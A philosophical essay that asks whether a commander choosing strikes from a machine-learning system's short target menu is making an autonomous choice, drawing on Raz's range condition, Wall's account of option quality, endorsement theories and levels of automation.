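# How many options an autonomous choice needs, and whether choosing from a machine's list of targets meets the condition

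## Target menus and the question of whose decision it is

A decision-support system is software that gives people information or recommendations for a decision they remain formally free to make. Such systems go back to the 1970s, and doctors, air traffic controllers and soldiers use them. More recently, armed forces have begun to use machine-learning versions to find targets. The software searches sensor data for possible targets, sorts them, and shows some of them, the target menu, to an officer who decides what to strike.

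Philosophers of autonomy, meaning a person's government of his own choices, have long disagreed about whether a choice can be someone's own if he had very few options. They have mostly considered choices of career, marriage and religion. The same question arises when an officer on duty chooses from a target menu, often in minutes, after software has removed most of the options he might have chosen.

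The officer's part in the decision separates decision-support systems from autonomous weapons, which, once someone has switched them on, can identify, select and apply force to a target with no further human step. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the two by their place in the targeting cycle, which they condense into four phases: setting the goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons belong only to the third phase, while decision-support systems can shape several. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher may fire on the bus, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does no harm unless a person acts on it.

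The user of a decision-support system is supposed to be a real check on it. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, describe the user's role as a power to accept, revise or reject what the software offers, and they stress that designers grant this power on purpose. Blanchard and Bruun are less sure that the distinction between these systems and autonomous weapons always holds in use. Someone who relies too heavily on the software can end up passively approving its recommendations, and the system then starts to resemble an autonomous weapon that is slower to fire.

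### Where the options drop out

Suppose a commander must weaken an enemy brigade's air defence within six hours. Full intelligence would support forty lawful targets. Thirty are near-identical missile launchers, and the other ten are of different kinds, such as radars, a command vehicle, a generator and a store of reload missiles. The commander's screen shows three targets.

Thirty-seven targets have gone missing, and they can go missing at four points.

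The first loss occurs at the sensors. A drone camera cannot see a launcher under cloud, and a radar receiver cannot detect a radar that its crew has switched off. Suppose the sensors miss nine targets, six launchers and three of the others, so that thirty-one leave some trace in the data. Unlike the targets lost later, these nine are unknown to everyone on the commander's side, and he would probably have lacked them even without any software.

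The software's classifier then labels what the sensors have recorded. Older decision-support systems followed rules that programmers wrote. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024) that a machine-learning classifier identifies an object as a missile by how closely it matches the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. The result is a matter of degree. In the ICRC's example, the software identifies a vehicle as an enemy battle tank with 85 per cent confidence. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, and only objects that score at or above it go forward.

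Raising the threshold keeps more farm lorries off the list but also excludes more real targets. There is good reason to set it high, since a lorry may have a family in it. But a high threshold may exclude some kinds of target more than others. If the training data held thousands of pictures of launchers and only a few dozen of military generators, launchers will tend to score high and generators low, even when both are clearly present. With *t* at 0.85, a real generator that scores 0.70 is left off the list. Suppose that in the commander's case twenty launchers, one radar and the command vehicle pass. His list then has twenty-two targets and is missing eight of the ten unusual ones.

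*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes decision-support systems that generate possible courses of action, evaluate them and rank them, giving the decision-maker a structured set of options. To rank targets, the software has to weigh factors such as how much a strike would weaken the air defence, how soon a weapon could arrive and how many civilians live nearby. Whoever sets those weights has already decided part of what the commander is trying to do.

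If the software scores each target separately, ranking also puts near-identical targets next to each other, because their scores are nearly the same. Suppose that the twenty launchers score between 0.90 and 0.93 and the command vehicle scores 0.89. A rule that keeps the ten highest scores would drop the command vehicle, even though its score is only slightly lower. A designer can correct for this by reserving places for different kinds of target, but only if they notice the problem. This example assumes that the system keeps ten targets, by whatever rule.

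Public accounts of actual systems do not always show a ranking of targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) describes a ranking, within the United States military's targeting platform, of the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a given strike. That ranking narrows the choice of how to attack rather than whom to attack, though the mechanism is much the same.

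The display is the last filter. Suppose ten targets remain after the earlier steps, but the commander sees only three, either because the screen has no room for more or because the designers decided that an officer in a hurry can compare three properly and ten only badly. The three may all be launchers, or they may be a launcher, the radar and the command vehicle. Both menus are the same length, and the commander may be unable to tell how either was produced.

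Filtering is not wrong in itself. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. CSIS cites this estimate to explain why the Pentagon wanted such software. Civil aviation also filters information deliberately, even when the stakes are highest. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an engine that catches fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has reached a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until some seconds have passed, because a bell at the wrong moment could lead the pilots into a worse mistake. Few people would say that this delay takes the decision away from the pilots.

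Even before the software came, commanders chose from a handful of proposals prepared by staff officers, but they could ask those officers what they had left out and why. In a report for the ICRC, Arthur Holland Michel writes that when one system merges many steps, each of which used to involve a person, into a single output, the human may be left with "either approving or negating a proposed plan for the use of force". The Royal Australian Air Force warns in a short teaching note that AI can also "quietly shrink command choice by filtering options before leaders decide".

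### A scale for the machine's share

Engineers have had a vocabulary for this since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people and computers could share the work of steering underwater vehicles from a distance. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never meant the scale as a guide to design. The table follows Sheridan's condensed 1992 wording, which Inagaki reproduces. The right-hand column states what each level leaves to the person.

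| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Finds the options and chooses |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Chooses from all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Chooses from the few |
| 4 | Suggests one | Takes it or looks for another |
| 5 | Suggests one and carries it out on approval | Approves or withholds approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stops it in time, or does not |
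| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns what has happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer so decides | May or may not hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Has no part |

Levels 2 to 5 cover decision support. At each of these levels nothing happens without the person's approval, so their formal authority stays the same, but they have fewer options to choose from. They see all the alternatives at level 2, a few at level 3, and only one at level 4. At level 5 that one option needs only their approval to go ahead. At level 6 the action goes ahead if the person says nothing.

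The commander with three targets on his screen is at level 3, which seems to be a common arrangement. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers civilian software in which a person and a program analyse data together. In 20 of its 36 papers, the program offered a few options instead of the whole set.

The scale misses several distinctions that matter to the commander. Versions of it differ on level 3. The version on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, has the computer rank the alternatives by priority at that level but doesn't require it to discard any. A commander who can scroll down from the top three to the other thirty-seven is in a very different position from one whose list stops at three. The scale also doesn't account for variety, so three launchers count the same as three targets of different kinds.

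The word "complete" at level 2 raises a further difficulty, because a menu can list every target that reached it and still be very short. Inagaki reports that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale by splitting the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it, and by giving each function its own level. A system could then show the commander every target in its database, which seems generous as a level 2 for the decision, after heavy automation of the first two functions had kept most of the forty out of the database.

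*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects more generally that a single scale from human control to computer control builds in a trade-off that designers need not accept. It proposes two separate dimensions, so that a system can score high on both. Applied to targeting, this would mean that software can do all the filtering and still leave the commander in charge, provided that he can lower the threshold, change the weights in the ranking and call up what the system dropped. That seems right, but it makes his control depend on what he can reach beyond the three targets and on whether six hours gives him enough time to reach it.

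### What would make the decision his

The target menu is the list the system shows the commander, while his option set is everything he could actually choose in the situation, on the menu or off it. His off-menu options could include sending a drone to look again at a wooded hill, asking his staff for a target that the software left out, or jamming the radars and striking nothing. So a menu of three targets does not mean he has exactly three options. How much his option set differs from the menu depends on his time, his authority and what he knows. A generator that fell below the system's threshold may still be an option if an analyst can find it in the data. A launcher that no sensor has recorded is hardly an option, although no rule forbids him to fire at it.

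In practice, a commander shown a menu of targets tends to neglect the alternatives. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people base their judgements on the information in front of them and treat what is absent as if it did not exist. The listed targets are easy to see, but examining and rejecting them and thinking of another course of action take effort. The list may also anchor the commander's later judgements, keeping them close to what he first saw.

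That worry concerns what philosophers call the psychological conditions of autonomy. These require, for example, that a person reflect on what he is doing and endorse the motives he acts on, rather than merely being driven by them. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation despite signs that it is wrong, threatens such conditions. Better training and more time might restore them.

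Situational conditions concern what surrounds the chooser, including the options available to him. They can fail while the conditions internal to the chooser hold, and the reverse is also possible. A commander might have all forty targets before him, each fully described, but be so tired that he picks the first one he sees. The options are all there, so whatever is wrong with his choice lies in his own thinking. Another commander, who is rested, sceptical and well trained, might study his three targets for an hour, know why he prefers the second, and stand by those reasons afterwards, but have no practical way to learn of any other target. If something is missing from his decision, further thought about those three targets will not supply it.

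Whether anything is missing depends on the range condition, which is a claim about situations. The condition, which Joseph Raz defended, holds that autonomous choice requires an adequate range of significant options. In a case like this, it would protect authorship. A decision is authored when it counts as the chooser's own work. A registrar who stamps a valid application brings about a legal result that would not have come about without him, but the decision was made elsewhere, so he did not author it.

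Authorship in this sense differs from legal responsibility. The ICRC holds that individuals and their commanders are responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful, and that no one can transfer this responsibility to a machine. On that view, the rested commander answers for the strike however his menu came about, even if he did little to shape the decision, and the law may have excellent reasons to insist on this. Authorship also doesn't make a decision good, since a commander may be the full author of a terrible strike or have little part in choosing one that happens to be the best available.

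The tired commander's failure is familiar, and almost every theory of autonomy addresses it. The rested commander is the harder case. He chooses carefully from a short list of targets that software has selected for him, and theories of autonomy differ on whether the narrowness of his options alone can prevent the decision from being his own.

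## What the range condition says and why anyone holds it

The range condition comes from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), by the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz. In its fourteenth chapter, Raz sets out what a person needs in order to be "part author of his own life". A person can only be part author, since nobody chooses their parents or their native language, but can still shape much of their life through their own decisions. Davradou and Wood (2000) apply the idea outside political philosophy, using it in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* to argue for conserving nature. Yet philosophers rarely discuss Raz's account in detail, according to *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025).

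Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains that Raz uses "autonomy" for both an achievement and a capacity. A person achieves autonomy when he has made his life through his own decisions. He has the capacity for autonomy when the conditions for that achievement hold, whether or not he uses it. Raz thinks the capacity matters only because using it matters.

The capacity for autonomy requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. Penner notes in *Taking Raz Seriously* that these conditions concern, respectively, the person himself, his surroundings, and his relations with other people. Penner adds that once all three hold, one can reasonably ask the person what he has made of his life.

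Raz says little about the mental abilities, which include reasoning competently, planning, and having some awareness of oneself. He says more about independence, which is easy to confuse with having options because people often coerce others by taking options away. But a manipulator may leave every option in place and steer his victim towards one of them. Two travellers may also face exactly the same options, one because a landslide has blocked the road and the other because an enemy has. For Raz, the enemy has invaded the second traveller's autonomy, while the landslide need not have invaded the first's.

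So the choice of the commander with three targets on his screen could fail to be autonomous for different reasons. If a superior had secretly rigged the ranking to make him strike what the superior wanted, the commander would lack independence even with all forty targets in front of him. But if the list is short because of cloud cover, or because the classifier was trained on too few pictures of generators, nobody has manipulated him. If his choice still isn't autonomous, it is because he has too little to choose from.

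Philosophers dispute how much it matters who or what removed an option. In his lecture *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall borrows a case in which a stranger tells you that your car will probably be damaged if you park in a certain spot. You take this for a threat, then learn that the stranger was trying to help by warning you about construction work overhead. Learning this does not improve your choice of parking spots. Wall thinks that unjust interference spoils the options it leaves, because a person then has to choose under its influence. But he expects the effect to be large only when the interference comes from someone closely involved in the person's life, such as an employer or a spouse. This might apply to the commander, since the armed forces employ him, though a threshold that somebody set in good faith is hardly unjust interference.

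### The Man in the Pit and the Hounded Woman

Raz explains the need for options with two invented cases. In the first, the Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and will spend the rest of his life there. He cannot climb out or call for help, but he has enough food and water to survive. He can still choose whether to eat now or a little later. In the retelling in *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II* (Polanowska-Sygulska, 2025), he can also choose whether to scratch the left side of his nose or the right. All his choices are trivial, and none has any effect beyond the next few hours.

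The Hounded Woman is on a desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Escaping it takes all her energy, intelligence and strength. Her choices matter a great deal, since hiding in the wrong cave could kill her, and she may become extraordinarily good at making them. But they all serve the aim of staying alive, and she has no chance to pursue any other.

Raz holds that neither of them is autonomous. The man's case shows that a person can have his needs met and make any number of choices every day without shaping his life. The woman's case shows that important choices are not enough either. More caves would help her survive, but she would still have nothing to do except survive. A person therefore needs some options with lasting and far-reaching effects, such as a choice of career or friends, and also some small ones, such as when to comb his hair. The small ones matter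 because someone who can never decide anything lightly, since every decision might be her last, has less control over her life than most people do.

The cases also help show that the range condition is separate from the other two. Both people could have excellent minds, and nobody is coercing or manipulating either of them. Wall uses the pit to argue against the view that a person needs only a sound mind and freedom from other people's control. He supposes that the man fell in by bad luck. If bad luck alone can stop someone leading his life on his own terms, then autonomy requires more of a person's surroundings than being left alone by others.

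To address the objection that the man's life is bad only because he would hate it, Wall imagines another person, who has almost no significant options but happens to lead exactly the life he wants and would have chosen. Wall thinks this person still lacks something, because he had no control over whether his life fit his values. Philosophers who think that autonomy consists in endorsing one's life and motives may disagree. The example isolates the disagreement, because the person is satisfied, clear-headed and free from interference, and lacks only options.

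### When a range is adequate

Raz offers several tests of whether a range of options is adequate, and none of them depends on the number of options. He remarks that a choice among hundreds of identical houses on identical sites is no choice at all compared with one between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. Two different options can therefore give more choice than hundreds of identical ones. Any reason for buying one of the identical houses is an equally good reason for buying the next, so the buyer has no basis for preferring one to another. Someone choosing between the flat and the suburban house can decide by whether they prefer a short journey to work or a garden.

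The commander's thirty launchers are like the identical houses. As far as the air defence is concerned, a menu of three launchers gives him no more choice than a menu of one. But if one launcher stands in a field and another beside a school, the choice between them matters a great deal, even though the software labels them the same. Whether a menu has variety depends on which differences count, and the scoring may not record the ones that matter most.

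Polanowska-Sygulska fears that this kind of filtering has made Raz's ideal obsolete. She draws on the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan, who describes how Facebook's algorithms show users more from the sources they click on and less from everything else. She concludes that refined discussion of autonomy has become futile in such a world. Her conclusion seems hasty, because if software narrows what people see, there is more reason to ask how much narrowing they can undergo and still be choosing for themselves. Raz's is one of the few accounts on which a narrow range is a problem in itself.

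Any two options differ in some way, so Raz needs a standard for variety, and he bases it on human capacities. An adequate range must let a person sustain, throughout his life, activities that together exercise all the capacities human beings have an innate drive to use, and must also leave him free to let any of them go undeveloped. People have drives to move about, use their senses, engage their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. A prisoner with ten thousand different crossword puzzles lacks an adequate range because the puzzles occupy his mind but don't exercise his body or his affections. Raz adds that culture trains and channels the drives, so what counts as adequate varies between societies.

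A range is also inadequate if every option except one would probably stop the person from continuing the life they already have. Burra cites Raz's example of a pianist whose fingers will be broken unless he obeys someone's demand. The pianist could refuse, and he might even live quite happily as something other than a pianist, but his options are still inadequate because only obedience lets him keep the life he has. His position is a milder version of the Hounded Woman's, since he could lose his career while she could lose her life.

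Many options exist only because a society maintains them. A person can design buildings alone but can be an architect only if there is a profession that recognises architects. Some of the commander's options depend on his organisation in the same way. He can send a target back for a second look only if his headquarters has a procedure for it and an analyst on shift to do it.

These tests work well for extreme cases, but they don't establish how many kinds of option a person needs, or how to weigh a shortage of lasting choices against an abundance of small ones. Raz himself called the question of how much control is enough "an enormously difficult problem". He was also writing about whole lives. Nobody expects a target menu to exercise a commander's imagination and affections, so the test of capacities can't be applied to it directly, though the point about variety can be applied much more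 easily.

### Why options should matter

John Stuart Mill had defended something close to the range condition in *On Liberty* (1859). He took from Wilhelm von Humboldt the idea that people need freedom and a "variety of situations" to develop. One of his reasons is that people, like plants, differ and cannot all thrive in the same climate. This supports variety in a society, but it doesn't show that each person needs a choice, since a plant can thrive in a climate that suits it without having had others to choose from.

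Mill's other reason works better for the individual. He thought that people exercise faculties such as judgement and foresight only when they choose, so a person who lets others plan his life has little use for these faculties and will let them weaken. But for the commander, this might be mainly an argument about training. An officer who practised for years with long and varied menus could keep his judgement sharp and still face a very short menu in battle, and Mill's argument would then give him no reason to object to the short one.

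Thomas Hurka's argument in *Perfectionism* (1993) applies to each choice separately. Hurka observes that a person who chooses realises one option and blocks the others, so the more options she has, the more she determines. Suppose that two commanders each destroy the same launcher. One had no other target available, while the other could have struck a radar or a command vehicle instead. The second commander also decided that the radar and the command vehicle would survive the attack, and so, on Hurka's account, determined more of what happened.

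Hurka's argument explains a case of Wall's in which a person weighs several options, picks the best, and later learns that it was the only one he really had. Wall expects him to feel that his choice lacked something. On Hurka's account it did, because he ruled nothing out. The same could easily happen with a target menu, since a commander might choose carefully among three launchers without knowing that two had driven off an hour earlier.

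On its own, though, Hurka's argument gives too much weight to the number of options. A commander who picks one launcher out of thirty identical ones has blocked twenty-nine others, but this doesn't seem to make the decision much more his own than if there had been two. The argument must be combined with Raz's point about variety. It also seems to require that the chooser know about the options he turns down, since a commander who has never heard of the generator leaves it standing without deciding to spare it.

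Raz's theory of value suggests a further reason for wanting several options. Raz thinks that many valuable things are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either (Floyd, 2016, *Raz on practical reason and political morality*). Medicine and law may be like this as careers. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly higher salary in law, would make it the better choice, and for most people it wouldn't.

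When options are incommensurable, reason rules out the foolish ones and often leaves several eligible options, any of which a reasonable person in that position could choose. Which one he picks depends on his tastes and existing goals. Who is choosing therefore matters much more than it would if one option were plainly best, since every competent person would then choose that option. Wall quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that people express their individuality in these choices, which the objective ranking of values does not settle.

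Suppose the commander can strike either a radar or the store of reload missiles. Losing the radar would leave the brigade partly blind tonight, though it may have a replacement working tomorrow. Losing the reload store wouldn't affect what it can see, but it would run short of missiles in three days. Good officers could disagree about which matters more. If the software ranks one target above the other, its weights determine the answer to a question that reasoning alone doesn't settle and that was the commander's to decide.

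How often this happens is less clear. People choose careers with many purposes in mind, but the commander's targets all serve one purpose, weakening an air defence within six hours, so one of them may be the best. His tastes also shouldn't decide who dies. The argument is strongest where the orders leave the aim partly open and the commander has to judge what would count as success.

### Whether one has to be a perfectionist

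Raz's political theory is a form of perfectionism, the view that a state may help people lead good lives and need not stay neutral about which lives are good. His next chapter, *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), recommends a mild version, in which the state avoids coercion and looks after the conditions that let many valuable ways of life flourish. He also holds that autonomy requires only morally acceptable options, though *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds these claims too strong. A reader who rejects these views might think they must also reject the range condition.

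But liberals who think that the state should not judge how people live can also value a wide range of options. Ronald Dworkin argued in "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985) that a government may protect a culture that offers people many distinct possibilities without deciding which of them are worth more. Ben Colburn, in *Autonomy and Liberalism* (2010), defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and argues that a state can promote it without promoting any particular view of what is valuable. Such a state would still have reason to care whether people had enough options to choose from.

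Much of the debate over Raz is about who must supply the options. Raz says governments have a duty to provide everyone with an adequate range, which on Floyd's reading can require public money for minority religions, cultures and art forms. Floyd objects that reasonable people, as Raz describes them, will mostly pursue the goals they already have. An opera lover is not irrational to refuse to pay for an art form she doesn't enjoy, so the duty will often go unfulfilled. Penner doubts that private law (contracts and property) has much to do with widening people's options. Both objections concern what others owe the Man in the Pit, so he would still lack autonomy even if they succeeded.

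### Wall on the quality of options

Wall accepts that autonomy needs options, and treats autonomy as one of the things that make a life go well for the person living it. He then asks which set of options would be best for that person. He starts with the simple proposal that the most robust set is always best. Robustness is his term for a single score that combines the number of options with their variety, assuming someone has worked out how to weigh the two against each other.

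Wall and others, including Gerald Dworkin, reject this. One of Wall's reasons is that people have an interest in closing off some of their future options. Someone who marries gives up many later options, and may do so as part of living on her own terms. Under a rule that always favoured the largest range, this would count against her.

Another reason is that some options are harmful to have. Wall calls an option enticing if people tend to take it up once it is available. His extreme example is the song of the Sirens, which no sailor could hear and resist. A person who knows in advance that an option will lead him away from his own plans can prefer a smaller set without it. Similarly, a large, easily visible target on a menu could distract a commander from the mission. If he asked his staff to take it off the screen, he would be exercising control over his decision, even though he would have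 fewer options.

A good set of options therefore needs quality as well as robustness, and Wall divides quality into perceived and actual value. If a person sees no point in any of his options, he can't lead his life on his own terms, however good the options really are. Perceived value is enough for autonomy itself, since someone who pursues a worthless project that he thinks worthwhile can still act autonomously. Wall includes actual value because he also wants to know how much autonomy contributes to a person's well-being, and he thinks the autonomous pursuit of something worthless contributes little or nothing.

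Suppose two of the radars on a commander's list of targets are really inflatable decoys. His options look as good to him as real radars would. A strike on a decoy may be as much his own as any other strike, though it achieves nothing. The parallel with Wall is imperfect, because Wall is concerned with what is good for the chooser, and striking an enemy radar isn't meant to improve the commander's own life. But the distinction between perceived and actual value still applies.

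Wall also considers the proposal that everyone needs a choice in a few basic areas, such as work, intimate relationships, political activity and the expression of opinions. He objects that it does not account for the commitments particular people have already made. His example is a man who has built his life around a family farm. If the market drives such farms out of business, he may still have dozens of occupations to choose from, but none that lets him continue the life he chose. Wall calls an option vital if a person needs it to live the life they have chosen.

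Wall makes a related complaint about Raz's test of capacities. The Old Order Amish, a religious community that keeps apart from much of modern society, seem to pass the test because they can move about, use their senses and occupy their minds, but Wall thinks their community fails to give them an adequate range of options. The test is also based on drives that all human beings share, although what a person needs depends partly on his own nature. Wall concedes that a longer list of drives might deal with the Amish. The point about individual differences is more fundamental, because it means nobody can tell whether a range is adequate without knowing a good deal about the person who has it.

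If that is right, it is hard to design a target menu that is adequate for every user. A commander might have promised an infantry unit a safe route for its helicopters by dawn, and the only target that matters to that promise is the radar covering the route. His menu might offer a launcher, a generator and the command vehicle, all real, valuable and quite different from one another, but not the radar. A designer who checked the menu for variety would not notice the problem.

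Wall's most general criticism is of the word "adequate". Suppose someone could give Henry another option that would engage his interest without tempting him off course. If Henry's autonomy matters, this is a reason to add the option, even if his range is already adequate. Wall concludes that we should ask which range would be optimal for a person, not just which would be adequate.

This is persuasive as advice to someone supplying the options, but less helpful for deciding whether a choice was someone's own. A commander whose menu was slightly worse than the best possible one is still the author of his decision, since otherwise nobody would ever be the author of anything. Authorship may come in degrees, but to say that the decision was no longer his, we need some idea of how limited a menu can be before that happens, and that brings back the problem of adequacy that Raz found so difficult.

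Wall allows that a range of options could be called adequate if it is the best a person can have while everyone else gets their fair share. The family farmer's neighbours, for example, may not owe him the subsidies that would keep his farm going. But Wall warns that this use of the word would be misleading, because a range could be adequate in that sense and still leave the farmer without what he needs to live on his own terms. A society may be right to let the farm fail, but it shouldn't conclude that he still has enough options. An army could make the same mistake. With six hours to act and a tired staff, it may have excellent reasons to show a commander only three targets, and those reasons could justify the short list without making it wide enough for the commander's decision to be autonomous.

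## Whether careful deliberation can make up for missing options

Suppose the commander's screen shows only one target, a launcher. He studies the images, asks how many civilians live nearby and works out how losing the launcher would affect the brigade. He also asks himself whether he wants to strike because it would help or because a superior is waiting for results. He decides it is because it would help, and he is content to be someone who acts for that reason. He then orders the strike. On one influential view, his decision is autonomous even though he never saw the other thirty-nine targets.

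### Autonomy as endorsement

The best-known versions of this view come from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. Both start from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. In 1971, Frankfurt called the craving a first-order desire and the wish to be rid of it a second-order desire. He compared two addicts who cannot resist a drug. One hates his craving and takes the drug against his will. The other is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have resisted it.

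Dworkin treated autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them, or try to change them, in light of one's higher-order values. He required that nobody had manipulated the reflection, but he allowed that an autonomous person could be a follower, or even a slave. The general definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) similarly concerns whether a person lives by motives that he takes as his own and that no outside force has distorted, and it has no separate clause about options.

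Endorsement explains what is wrong when the tired commander picks the first target he sees without reflecting. It also explains why extra options often add nothing. Gottfried Seebaß writes in *Freedom Without Choice?* that his television used to offer two programmes and now offers eighty, but that his freedom has not grown fortyfold, since he doesn't care about the other seventy-eight. A defender of endorsement could say the same about the radars and generators, since a commander who is satisfied with the launcher has lost nothing that mattered to him.

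But Seebaß knows what he is turning down. He argues that which options matter to a person depends partly on what that person wants, but that a want can't settle the question if the person formed it under pressure, in ignorance, or without considering what else he wanted. The commander formed his without knowing about the other targets, so the fact that he doesn't miss the generator is little evidence of whether he would have cared about it.

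### The locked room and the contented slave

John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* describes a case in which someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he has longed to see, and locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company, and stays. Locke concludes that he stays willingly but is not at liberty to leave. Seebaß uses a version in which the man wrongly believes that he could leave. He uses it to argue against writers, including the physicist Max Planck, who think that freedom depends on which options seem open to the person choosing.

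A defender of endorsement can accept Locke's conclusion that the man lacks liberty, but reply that he stays for his own reasons and that autonomy is about his reasons. This seems right as far as his reasons go. Yet before he woke up and had any reasons, the lock had already determined that he would be in the room all evening. The commander is in a better position because he can spare the launcher by withholding his order. But he did not determine that the target would be a launcher rather than a radar.

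Frankfurt's other argument against the need for alternatives, from 1969, uses cases with a counterfactual intervener, someone who stands ready to force a person to do something but never has to, because the person does it anyway. He concluded that people can be morally responsible for what they could not have avoided. Seebaß thinks the argument fails. Even if it succeeds, it is about responsibility, which is not the same as autonomy, as David Enoch points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020). Someone might be fully responsible for joining a cult and obeying its leader's every rule, and still have a much less autonomous life as a result.

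The contented slave is a more difficult case for the endorsement view. He has no say over his work or his home, but he has thought about his life and approves of it. If endorsement is enough, he is autonomous. A defender might ask how he came to approve. Oppressed people sometimes adjust their wishes to what they can get, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Enoch argues that these preferences fall short of full autonomy when injustice has caused them, and Dworkin's rule against manipulated reflection would exclude some of the same cases.

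This reply doesn't cover every contented slave. One may have formed his values as a free man and later found that they happened to suit a life of service. It also doesn't cover the commander, whose values nobody has distorted. If his decision is defective, the history of his preferences can't explain why.

Alternatively, the defender could say slavery is compatible with autonomy if the slave chose it. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall takes from Joel Feinberg a distinction between an autonomously chosen life and autonomous living. Mill needed this distinction when he wrote about Mormon polygamy. He condemned it for chaining half the community, but thought the state should not forcibly intervene, because the women had married voluntarily. Wall supposes for the sake of argument that they had chosen autonomously. Their lives would then be autonomously chosen, but they would not be living autonomously,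 because they no longer made their own decisions.

Still, an earlier choice can matter. Seebaß observes that a parachutist in the air can only go down, yet we call it a free jump because he chose to jump. A commander who told his staff last week to show him only launchers, knowing what this would exclude, is in a similar position. He helped create the short menu, unlike a commander who inherited the setting from his predecessor. But the parachutist could have stayed in the aircraft, and the commander could have kept the radars on his list, so the jump doesn't show that a choice can be made without options.

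### Getting what one would have chosen

Suppose the software has learned the commander's priorities so well that it can pick, from all the targets in its database, the one he would have picked himself. It shows him only that target, and would show a different one if his priorities were different. A defender of endorsement could argue that the missing options are now harmless, because the commander gets the target he would have chosen from the full list.

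Wall's satisfied person, who happens to lead the life he wants without having chosen it, can be in much the same situation. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall describes him using the economist Amartya Sen's idea of counterfactual freedom. The person gets something because he would choose it if he could, although he never makes the choice. Wall thinks this is not enough for autonomy. The satisfied person's case is a better test of endorsement than the slave's, because nobody has wronged him and his own values affect what happens to him.

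Not everyone will share Wall's intuition. A commander whose aide knows him well enough to bring only the file he would have asked for is unlikely to feel that the aide has taken over his job. But he can ask the aide what other files there were, and change his mind after seeing them.

The software may also have nothing to predict. In the earlier choice between a radar and a store of reload missiles, good officers could disagree about which mattered more. A commander might only find out which he preferred by comparing them, and until he did, there might be no fact about which he would choose. The software would then be making the choice rather than predicting it. This objection is much weaker when one target is plainly the best, since any competent officer would choose it and the prediction is easy.

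Wall gives the example of a person who thought he was choosing among several options when only one was real. If autonomy depended only on how he deliberated, learning the truth shouldn't matter to him, because his reasoning would have been the same either way. Wall thinks it does matter, because autonomy depends partly on what a person could have done if he had decided differently. He stresses that the example has nothing to do with determinism or free will, because the person was wrong about his circumstances.

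The commander who picks one of three launchers without knowing that the other two have driven away is mistaken about his options. If he had picked either of those, his missile would have hit an empty field. A defender of endorsement might reply that the order was still up to him, and that he lacked only the power to make a different order succeed. This is partly right, since he could have given any of three orders and he chose one for good reasons. But he would be wrong to think that he had spared the other two launchers, because his reasons for preferring the first don't explain why they survived.

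The officer with a short list can make the opposite mistake and not know about an option he has, such as a generator that an analyst could find in the data within an hour. On an endorsement theory, he and the mistaken deliberator can both be fully autonomous, because both carefully considered the options they believed they had.

### Non-alienation and sovereignty

Part of the disagreement may come from using "autonomy" to mean two things, which Enoch distinguishes as non-alienation and sovereignty. A person has non-alienation over a matter to the extent that his own values or deep commitments determine it. He has sovereignty over it if he has the last word. The two usually go together, but a state might impose a policy on someone that fits his principles perfectly, without asking for his consent. He would then have non-alienation over the policy but not sovereignty.

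The man in Locke's room and the contented slave seem to be in the same position. Their situations fit what they value, but they don't have the last word. Endorsement theories capture something close to non-alienation, so they give a plausible account of the first half of each case. But endorsement is not quite the same as non-alienation as Enoch understands it. He does not think every commitment counts, and he does not treat alienation as a feeling, so a person could be alienated without noticing.

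This could happen to the commander. If all he wants is to weaken the air defence, and the launcher is as good a target as any, the strike fits his values. But if he promised the infantry a safe route and the menu leaves out the radar covering it, he may wholeheartedly endorse the strike on the launcher even though he would have chosen the radar had it been listed. A short menu can thus keep an officer from acting on his own commitments, and he may be unable to tell whether it has.

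Whether the commander has sovereignty depends on which decision is in question. Enoch notes that people can have or lack the last word about which options are available to them, as well as about what is done to them. The commander has the last word on whether to strike this launcher, but not on which of the brigade's forty targets to consider, because the sensors, the threshold and the ranking had settled most of that before he looked at the screen. His superiors could truthfully say that nobody fires without his approval, even though other people had decided what he would be asked to approve.

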